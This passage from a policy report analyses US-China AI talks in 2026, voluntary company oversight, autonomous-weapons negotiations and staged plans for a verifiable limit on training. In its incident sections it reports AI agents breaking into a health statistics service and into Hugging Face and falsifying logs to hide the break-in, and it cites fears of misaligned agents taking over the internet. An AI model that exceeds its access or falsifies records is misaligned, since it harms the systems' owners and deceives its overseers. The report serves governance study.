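|---|---|---|
| Name of the forum | Super Intelligence Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
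| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next session | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Topics expected in November | Testing models before release, and keeping human judgement in command | None listed |
| Wider rules | Trump opposes "globalist regulation" | A central role for the UN |

The White House also announced that the two leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and kept using "artificial intelligence".

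The wording could affect what the channel covers. Four days after the White House announced the agreement, Trump ordered officials to propose a federal definition of "super intelligence" (SI) within sixty days. The United States had therefore promised to report "SI incidents" before officially defining SI. If the definition covered only the most advanced systems, a serious accident with an ordinary model might count as an incident for China but not for the United States.

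### Testing practices and military decisions

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command of them. He also warned against illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the dialogue listed none of these subjects, so it is unclear whether they were a joint agenda or an American one. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the next session would be on 27 November.

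Six days after the speech, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips and servers. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent's department had written the rule with the National Security Council. Bessent was therefore in charge of building trust over AI while also tightening the controls that China most resents. The talks continued despite the rule. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

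The next day Bessent told the television channel CNBC that the leaders had agreed on more than that. He described the understanding in three ways during the interview:

- humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes
- AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions"
- nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

The three versions would apply differently to an AI system on a warship that shoots down incoming missiles faster than its crew could react. The first would forbid the system to fire without human involvement, while the other two would probably allow it, because one interception is hardly a major operation. None of the three defines "involved". An officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is involved, but may not be making the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that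 commanders under pressure could come to depend on such recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay with humans.

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting contains the understanding. Xi's published remark about human control is compatible with Bessent's account but does not mention military decisions. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", which suggests the subject did come up. The understanding is still weaker than the nuclear one of 2024, because China could dispute its wording or deny agreeing to it without contradicting anything it has published.

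### What an alert would need

The two governments still have to work out how the incident channel will operate. In September, Berkowitz noted that it was unclear what would trigger a warning. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that the public statements still did not define a reportable incident, name anyone to run the channel or explain what either side should do after an alert. It also cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

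Analysts disagree about where the threshold should be. Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

A recent case shows how much these thresholds differ. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal training exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached any patient records. If the service had been Chinese, the incident would have met Triolo's test but probably not Chan's. Because it was Australian, the United States might have had no reason to tell China, although the same model could have entered a Chinese system next.

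As Triolo has argued, domestic reporting has to come before a shared threshold, but neither country is ready for it. According to Lee and Hedlin, no American federal law requires developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, and bills that would require this have stalled in Congress. Some states have their own laws. California's, for example, generally gives large developers fifteen days to report a critical incident to a state office. A federal task force is working on ways to report incidents, but it is not a regulator.

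China's government has more power over its companies than the US government does, but Lee and Hedlin find that several agencies share responsibility and some lack the necessary expertise. Many of the best specialists work at private research institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models or internal logs. China therefore mainly lacks a team that could understand what companies report, while the United States mainly lacks a legal duty for companies to report.

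Triolo's order makes sense, but it carries a risk if each country writes its reporting law alone. Suppose American law required companies to report any unauthorised access, and Chinese law required them to report only incidents that caused large financial losses. Both systems could work as intended and still collect reports of different incidents. The governments would then have to change their laws or settle for warnings about the few incidents that met both definitions. They could avoid this by agreeing on a rough definition first, even if they set the exact threshold only after companies had started to report.

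A duty to report would not guarantee a quick warning either. In July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. OpenAI says it took about a week to establish that its agents were probably responsible. A direct line to Beijing would have been little help that week, because nobody in Washington could have known what to report.

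McGuire thinks the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most that the two governments' relationship will allow, though he sees value in talks that help each side understand the risks. Melanie Sisson of Brookings is slightly more hopeful, and thinks even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. Their views are compatible, because the missing pieces of the channel are small compared with a limit on training, and the governments could settle them without a better relationship.

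### Resistance to slowing down

Neither the US nor China has offered to slow its AI development. According to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*, Trump wrote before the September summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", adding "That is China's position also". At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he rejected international rules that would "control or stifle" the technology. He also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not rules that would destroy trillions of dollars of value.

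There is less evidence of China's position. Chinese officials say they want to promote AI's development as well as govern it, which suggests that they do not favour a slowdown. But the claim that China shares Trump's position comes from Trump himself, and he also contradicted it. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, he told reporters after the Washington summit that the Chinese wanted to stop American progress because the United States was so far ahead.

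Some Chinese commentators suspect the opposite. According to Asia Times, they said Washington had asked for the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, and they expected Washington to tighten its controls further. If each side believes the other is using safety talks to win the race, even a sincere proposal for a limit will look like a trick. This may be one reason the talks have stayed limited to incidents, which both countries would rather avoid regardless of who is ahead.

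### Auditors before standards

Meanwhile, American developers have accepted some oversight at home. On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each company promised technical safeguards against dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, an internal team to check the safeguards, an external auditor, and an independent board committee.

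The accord is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it appoints no common auditor and sets no single testing method. According to Lee and Hedlin, it also does not require companies to notify regulators of problems and sets no deadline for doing so. The signatories did accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

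Officials and companies met again on 3 December to set dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how they will introduce technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
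| 31 January 2027, as an aim | Have the board committee meet to review compliance |

Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) quotes the White House statement at greater length, and the quotation shows that the December deadline is for a "roadmap and timeline", not for the controls themselves. The companies will therefore hire their auditors up to a month before they have to adopt the standards. This is a small example of creating the oversight body first, and it could work well if the auditors helped write standards they could check. But each company hires its own auditor, so it could also choose one that would accept easy standards.

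The accord provides no international verification. The auditors report to the companies' boards, no Chinese developer has signed, and China has no right to see the results. The accord therefore does nothing yet to reassure a government that doubts the American companies' word. At best, it might give those companies practice at being audited and produce records that a later agreement could use.

### Two more years on autonomous weapons

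Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons for much longer than frontier AI. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 members decide by consensus. Before the treaty's conference in Geneva in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on binding rules.

Their proposal failed, and the conference settled for talks until 2028 with no commitment to a binding result. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement. Max Tegmark, a physicist and campaigner, complained that states had only agreed to keep talking for a fourteenth year.

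The Associated Press report *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, published in the Los Angeles Times, attributes the delay to the consensus rule, under which the result tends to be whatever the most reluctant member will accept. Activists blame particular governments, mainly Russia and the United States, which want more freedom to develop such weapons.

The treaty's history suggests that the consensus rule, which lets reluctant governments delay everyone else, is only part of the cause. In 1995 its members agreed by consensus to ban blinding laser weapons, which no major power badly wanted. When they could not agree to ban landmines, supporters of a ban negotiated a separate treaty outside the convention and finished it in 1997. The United States, Russia and China have never joined it. Similarly, a majority vote on autonomous weapons would probably produce a treaty sooner,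 but without the countries that build the most advanced systems.

The United States also took different positions in different places that month. Bessent presented human involvement in military decisions as a major achievement of the Shenzhen meeting, while campaigners in Geneva accused his government of blocking stronger rules on the same subject. An unwritten understanding with one rival constrains a government much less than a treaty that lawyers and other governments can quote.

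### Preparation or avoidance

| Agreement | Threshold | Verification | Who oversees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Each company chooses its own | None between governments | The companies |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue, 2025 | None | None | The panel assesses research |
| US–China incident channel, September 2026 | Undefined | None | Two trade negotiators lead the dialogue; nobody has been named to run the channel |
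| White House Accord, 2026 | Each company's own standards | Auditors whom the companies hire | Company boards |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | "Major" military actions, undefined | None | Nobody |
| Autonomous weapons talks, November 2026 | Left for 2028 | Left for 2028 | The existing conference |

Governments have mostly started by creating institutions, but these have little oversight power. Governments have twice left companies to set capability thresholds, and they have not begun to negotiate verification of frontier AI. This order has let them agree on something every year without giving up anything they wanted to keep.

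The US–China dialogue could still be preparation for a treaty. In four months, the two countries went from agreeing to talk to choosing who would lead the talks, holding a first session and agreeing on an incident channel. The seismologists who helped prepare for the nuclear test ban also started without a treaty to support, but they ran joint trials, exchanged data and found out what did not work. The dialogue has not yet produced anything comparable in public.

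The incident channel is the best candidate for real preparation, because using it would require a government to admit an embarrassing failure to its main rival, perhaps while its own companies were still arguing about the cause. If officials define what counts as an incident, name a duty team and send each other test alerts, they will have built something that a larger agreement could use. If the channel is still undefined after another summit or two, it will be more likely that governments are avoiding a larger agreement than preparing for one.

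Both governments appear to be refusing limits on AI development much more than preparing for them. Trump has said openly that he does not want limits, and both governments have left them out of the dialogue's published purpose. Better procedures for incident alerts might make limits easier to negotiate later, but neither government has given that as a reason for the procedures.

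## Staged plans for an AI agreement

Most published plans for an AI agreement begin with steps about as small as those the United States and China took in 2026 and leave limits on development until later. They differ in the steps in between, and most contain little detail on what would make a government move from one stage to the next.

### From a declaration to a ban

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, has an appendix on how governments might reach such an agreement in six stages. The appendix presents this as a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation.

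In the first stage, the American and Chinese leaders promise to avoid certain uses of AI and not to be the first to use it for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. Both countries also start tracking chips and declare some of what they find. In the second stage, senior officials open secure channels. Once a year each side tells the other in confidence what its most consequential systems do and where its data centres are, and it gives notice of large training runs. In the third stage, the two governments negotiate the ban and test ways to check how chips are used. The treaty takes effect in the fourth stage. The last two stages cover research on building superintelligence safely and, eventually, building it.

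The drafters based the order on how governments have built up transparency in other fields. They add that early exchanges make one country less likely to mistake a sudden advance in the other's AI for preparation for an attack.

The drafters themselves give the best argument against moving this slowly when they warn that the longer an agreement takes, the more likely it is that some development will rule out reliable verification. Yet developers continue their work through the first three stages, and the appendix sets no dates or test for moving from one stage to the next. A government comfortable in the second stage could stay there for years and still appear to be cooperating.

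### A threshold that triggers audits

Scholefield and colleagues recommend a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which developers could train models above a compute threshold as long as auditors found the risk acceptable. National AI safety institutes would set the threshold, then examine models above it at intervals during development, with access to the models' inner workings. Accredited private firms would audit the developers' security and management. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, governments would have to ensure that the developer paused.

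The threshold comes first because it gives the institutes an easy way to pick out the models that deserve a close look. Scholefield and colleagues also separate what governments could do now from what needs more research. Security audits are ready because other dangerous industries already use them, and governments could soon require cloud companies to identify their customers. Researchers still have to work out how best to calculate the threshold and how chips could transmit data about their own activity. Companies should start reporting incidents early, partly because people may support strict rules only after they have seen concrete harm.

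The plan depends most on trust when a country would lose the most by pausing. For security reasons, an institute may be able to examine only the models developed in its own country, so the institutes would have to accept one another's results. If country A's best model came close to the limit of acceptable risk, A's own institute would decide whether A had to stop, and country B would have to believe it. Scholefield and colleagues would ideally like the plan to cover military models too, in which case B would have to trust A's institute even more. They suggest that an international institution could carry out inspections to reduce suspicion, but inspectors who count chips cannot settle a dispute about how dangerous a model is.

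### Accidents as a starting point

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, has a narrower plan. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue that governments would phase in. Officials would agree on definitions of AI risks and incidents, exchange information routinely, set up procedures for notifying each other, and review incidents together afterwards. The dialogue is modeled on a 1998 agreement under which the U.S. and Chinese armed forces discuss safety at sea.

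Godek and Elmgren start with incidents because Washington and Beijing have kept talks going when the meetings were regular, the subject was narrow and both sides benefited. Karson and Koh give further reasons in an earlier IAPS proposal, *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. Their channel would be voluntary and carry only technical facts, so it should give neither side an advantage. They worry that China might still demand concessions for taking part, as it has with previous channels, and think the best protection is for both governments to be about equally afraid of AI incidents.

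Karson and Koh also disagree with Triolo about order. Triolo would have each country require its companies to report incidents before the channel is set up. Karson and Koh accept that poor domestic reporting could cause confusion, but they would set up the channel anyway because mature reporting systems may arrive too late.

Karson and Koh recall that calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an air collision near Hainan in 2001. They would therefore put the AI channel in civilian agencies, which may be less exposed to political shocks than armed forces, and keep it in routine use. Even then, it is unclear who would answer. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, no single American institution is clearly in charge of evaluating models, let alone talking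 to China about their risks, and China has a similar problem.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, argue that the talks should remain a modest exchange of technical practices, without negotiation, and should not turn into arms control. Keeping the talks modest might well protect them from disputes over chips. Kimmel, a former diplomat, writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that unrelated issues derailed some earlier efforts. But if negotiators later wanted a limit, they would need another way to agree on one.

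### Five results for one meeting

Shortly before the talks of September 2026, a left-leaning think tank in Washington suggested what they should produce. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) lists five results:

1. an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns
2. a shared definition of a "genuine security threat", serious enough to justify slowing development
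3. a working group, with a date for its next meeting
4. a joint declaration in favour of publishing research on how to align AI systems with human intentions and control them
5. a joint statement by the two presidents.

The definition comes early because of two conditions that Chinese state television had published for the talks. The two sides had to separate genuine threats from technological competition, and the United States had to prove first, including through outside audits, that any rules worked equally well against its own companies. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has mostly met the second condition, and mentions state investigations of OpenAI and an Illinois law that requires independent audits of frontier models. That is generous, since the audits do not begin until January 2028.

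The proposal on research is one of the very few steps in these plans worth taking alone, so the countries do not need to settle who goes first. If American laboratories published their alignment research and China published nothing, the United States might still benefit, because Chinese developers could use it to make their own models safer.

The Center for American Progress reports the usual criticism that China would not act in good faith and that nobody could monitor an agreement. This objection is much weaker against a telephone line than against a limit on training. A more serious problem is that defining "loss of control" is much harder than setting up the line. The think tank notes that Chinese experts use many definitions of the term, and that a government can always find a reason to reject one. Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, suggests starting from three broad categories: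 misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions and systemic risks. Those would help officials plan an agenda, but a duty officer could not use them to decide whether to call. In September the two governments agreed on the channel and a next meeting, and left the definition for later.

### Pacing the frontier

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,300 people signed it, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on the technical and other tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI development becomes automated (quoted on Willison's weblog). They wanted the tools built first because society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). They therefore did not have to agree on whether or how to slow down. Nolan (2026) describes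 the tools as being for use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary.

One signatory, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, proposed an order in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, sets out three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of its own employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
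3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Evaluators come first because they could check any later promise about pace. They would work inside AI companies, as bank supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Amodei also expects companies to agree on standards more easily once evaluators are in place, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He says the steps need not follow strictly in order. In November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He also proposed legislation that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself.

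Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed to slow it. This criticism applies more to a company's voluntary promise than to Amodei's whole plan, because he wants governments to require evaluators everywhere.

Moving from the second step to the third is the harder problem. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a growing view that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone. Amodei's second step would solve this for American companies by slowing them together, but the United States would then be restraining itself before China had promised anything. Bessent rejected a pause on 8 September, saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Amodei would protect the American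 lead with export controls on chips, which would make it safer for the United States to go first. But these controls are also what China most resents, so they would give it less reason to follow.

A staged plan may also take too long. Amodei worries that a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months. Anthropic has conceded that earlier verification regimes took decades to build and said "We don't have that long", as quoted in CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

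### The orders compared

| Plan | Settles first | Settles second | Settles last |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, staged version | Promises about the use of AI, and some chip declarations | Secure channels, yearly disclosures and notice of large training runs | A ban on large training runs, then safe superintelligence |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | A compute threshold | Audits of models and developers | A pause, if the risk is unacceptable |
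| IAPS incident dialogue | Shared definitions | Routine exchange of information | Notification procedures and joint reviews |
| Center for American Progress | An emergency line | A definition of a genuine security threat | A statement by both presidents |
| Amodei | Evaluators inside companies | Standards and limits among democratic countries | Coordination with China |
| *The Scramble* | A rough limit with crude checks | A durable deal with mature verification | Safe superintelligence |

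The IAPS row follows the order in which Godek and Elmgren list the functions. Only *The Scramble* begins with a limit, because it assumes that an emergency has already frightened the governments into accepting one.

### A worked sequence

The following example shows what a staged agreement would have to specify. Its dates and pass marks are invented, and it is not a recommendation. A and B want to begin by telling each other about AI incidents and end with a binding limit on training.

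- **Stage one, months 1 to 6.** A and B open an incident channel, and their duty teams send each other test alerts without warning. Each government also gives a neutral country an encrypted list of its AI chips and their locations, and the neutral country releases both lists on the same day.
- **Stage two, months 7 to 18.** Each side declares every training run above 10²⁶ FLOP thirty days before it starts, counting later refinement. This reporting threshold lapses after twelve months unless both governments confirm or replace it. Each side also hosts one trial inspection, on the same dates, at a data centre that the other picks from its list. The inspectors count the chips and use a power meter to estimate the size of a test run, and the host then reveals the true figure.
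- **Stage three, months 19 to 30.** A joint secretariat takes over the declarations, repeats the inspections and works out what each country's chips were doing.
- **Stage four, from month 31.** A ban on training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP takes effect.

The parties move on only when they have the evidence for it:

| Transition | Evidence required | Who certifies it | If the evidence falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
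| From notices to reporting and inspections | Each team answers nine out of ten test alerts within 36 hours. Each chip list is within 5% of the other side's own estimate, or its owner explains the difference | The neutral country counts the answers. Each government judges the other's chip list | Stage one continues for three months. If the parties fail again, they keep only the incident channel |
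| From inspections to a secretariat | The chip counts match the lists to within 1%. The power estimates are within 30% of the true figures. Both governments have confirmed or replaced the threshold | Inspectors from A and B, with a chair from the neutral country | The inspectors repeat the failed check once. If it fails again, the threshold lapses in month 18 and no secretariat opens |
| From the secretariat to a limit | The secretariat has accounted for at least 93% of each country's chip-hours over a year | The secretariat certifies the figure. The two governments decide whether to accept the remaining risk | Declarations and inspections continue, and the secretariat reports again after six months |

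The 36 hours come from the MIRI draft, which gives a state that long to acknowledge another state's concern about compliance and five days to explain itself. The 93% depends on the size of the limit. If a country had a million of the chips used in earlier examples, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take about 7.9% of its yearly chip-hours. Accounting for 93% of them would leave only 7%, too little for such a run at the declared data centres.

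Each stage provides something the next one needs. Inspectors choose sites from the chip lists, and the trial inspections show what kind of staff the secretariat should hire. Neither country has to stop training until month 31, so cheating early gains a government little and does the other little harm. The drawback is that algorithms improve during the wait. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP after thirty months achieves what would have taken 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP at the start, so A and B might have to lower the limit before it takes effect.

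### If B refuses the trial inspection

Suppose in month ten A picks one of B's data centres to inspect, and B refuses to open it because the building also holds confidential commercial work. Since the two inspections were due on the same dates, A keeps its own data centre closed. A has revealed only its chip list and declarations.

The rules might give B thirty days to offer another site. A could also suggest a less revealing visit, in which inspectors count the chips but do not measure power. If B accepts, the sequence can resume, but the inspectors will have to come back for the rest of the evidence required for a secretariat. If B refuses even a count, secrecy is probably not its real objection. It may want better terms, or its list may be false.

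If no inspection takes place, no secretariat opens and the declarations end in month 18. A will have spent a year and a half on the agreement and given B a map of its data centres, which it cannot take back. But A will not have given up any training, and it will have learned that B was unlikely to accept the inspections that a limit would require.

B could also block the visit without openly refusing it, by rejecting every inspector A proposes. The MIRI draft gives a state 24 hours to open a suspected site but lets the state approve the inspectors, so it requires the technical body to keep lists of approved inspectors. A and B should likewise agree on inspectors in stage one, before either knows which site the other will pick.

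### If better algorithms overtake the threshold

In month seven, A declares a run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Six months later, a company in B releases an equally capable model trained with only 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. B was not required to declare that run and did not, so A had no warning. Lowering the threshold automatically by a factor of three a year would not have helped, because the threshold would still have been 5.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP when the model came out.

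A can ask for an early review or wait until the threshold lapses in month 18. Both governments then have a reason to agree on a new threshold, since without one neither will hear about the other's runs, though the side with more to hide has less reason to agree. If they choose 10²⁵, companies will have to declare more runs, which takes little work.

The planned ban is harder to fix. To cover the same capability, A and B might have to lower its threshold fivefold, from 10²⁷ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A prohibited run would then take only 1.6% of a country's yearly chip-hours, so the secretariat would have to account for more than 98.4% of them instead of 93%. If its instruments aren't good enough for that, which is possible, the governments would have to accept a looser limit, wait for better instruments, or switch off some of their chips and let inspectors seal them, which would leave fewer hours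 to account for.

### If one side nears a breakout between stages

In month twenty the secretariat has just opened and no limit applies. B declares a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and A's intelligence agencies believe that the resulting model could take over most AI research and give B a decisive lead. The run is legal. A's time to respond depends on how many chips B uses:

| Chips used | Length of the run | Warning, including the thirty days' notice |
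|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 145 days | About six months |
| 1,000,000 | 14 days | About six weeks |

A would first ask B to explain. Under the MIRI draft's deadlines, A would have an answer within five days, leaving more than five weeks even in the faster case. If the answer does not reassure A, talks on an early limit are unlikely to help while B expects a decisive lead.

A and B could prepare for this in stage one by giving each government the right to call a ninety-day freeze on all runs above 10²⁶ FLOP once a year. They would enforce it with whatever checks existed by then. A freeze called in month twenty would be a rough deal like the one in *The Scramble*, but with chip lists and trained inspectors already available. A might abuse the right, since a freeze hurts whichever side is ahead. Limiting each government to one freeze a year and applying it equally to both sides would reduce this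 problem but not remove it.

B might also ignore the freeze. A could then stop selling B chips or speed up its own training, but neither would undo the lead. Once in force, the MIRI draft would authorise sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes to stop a state from building superintelligence. A state that withdraws must give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. Strikes between nuclear powers could themselves cause a catastrophe. In the drafters' own scenario, these provisions start only in the fourth stage.

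The freeze is therefore the only one of these brakes that A and B could have ready in time. They would have to agree on it in the first months, while each still thinks it might fall behind.
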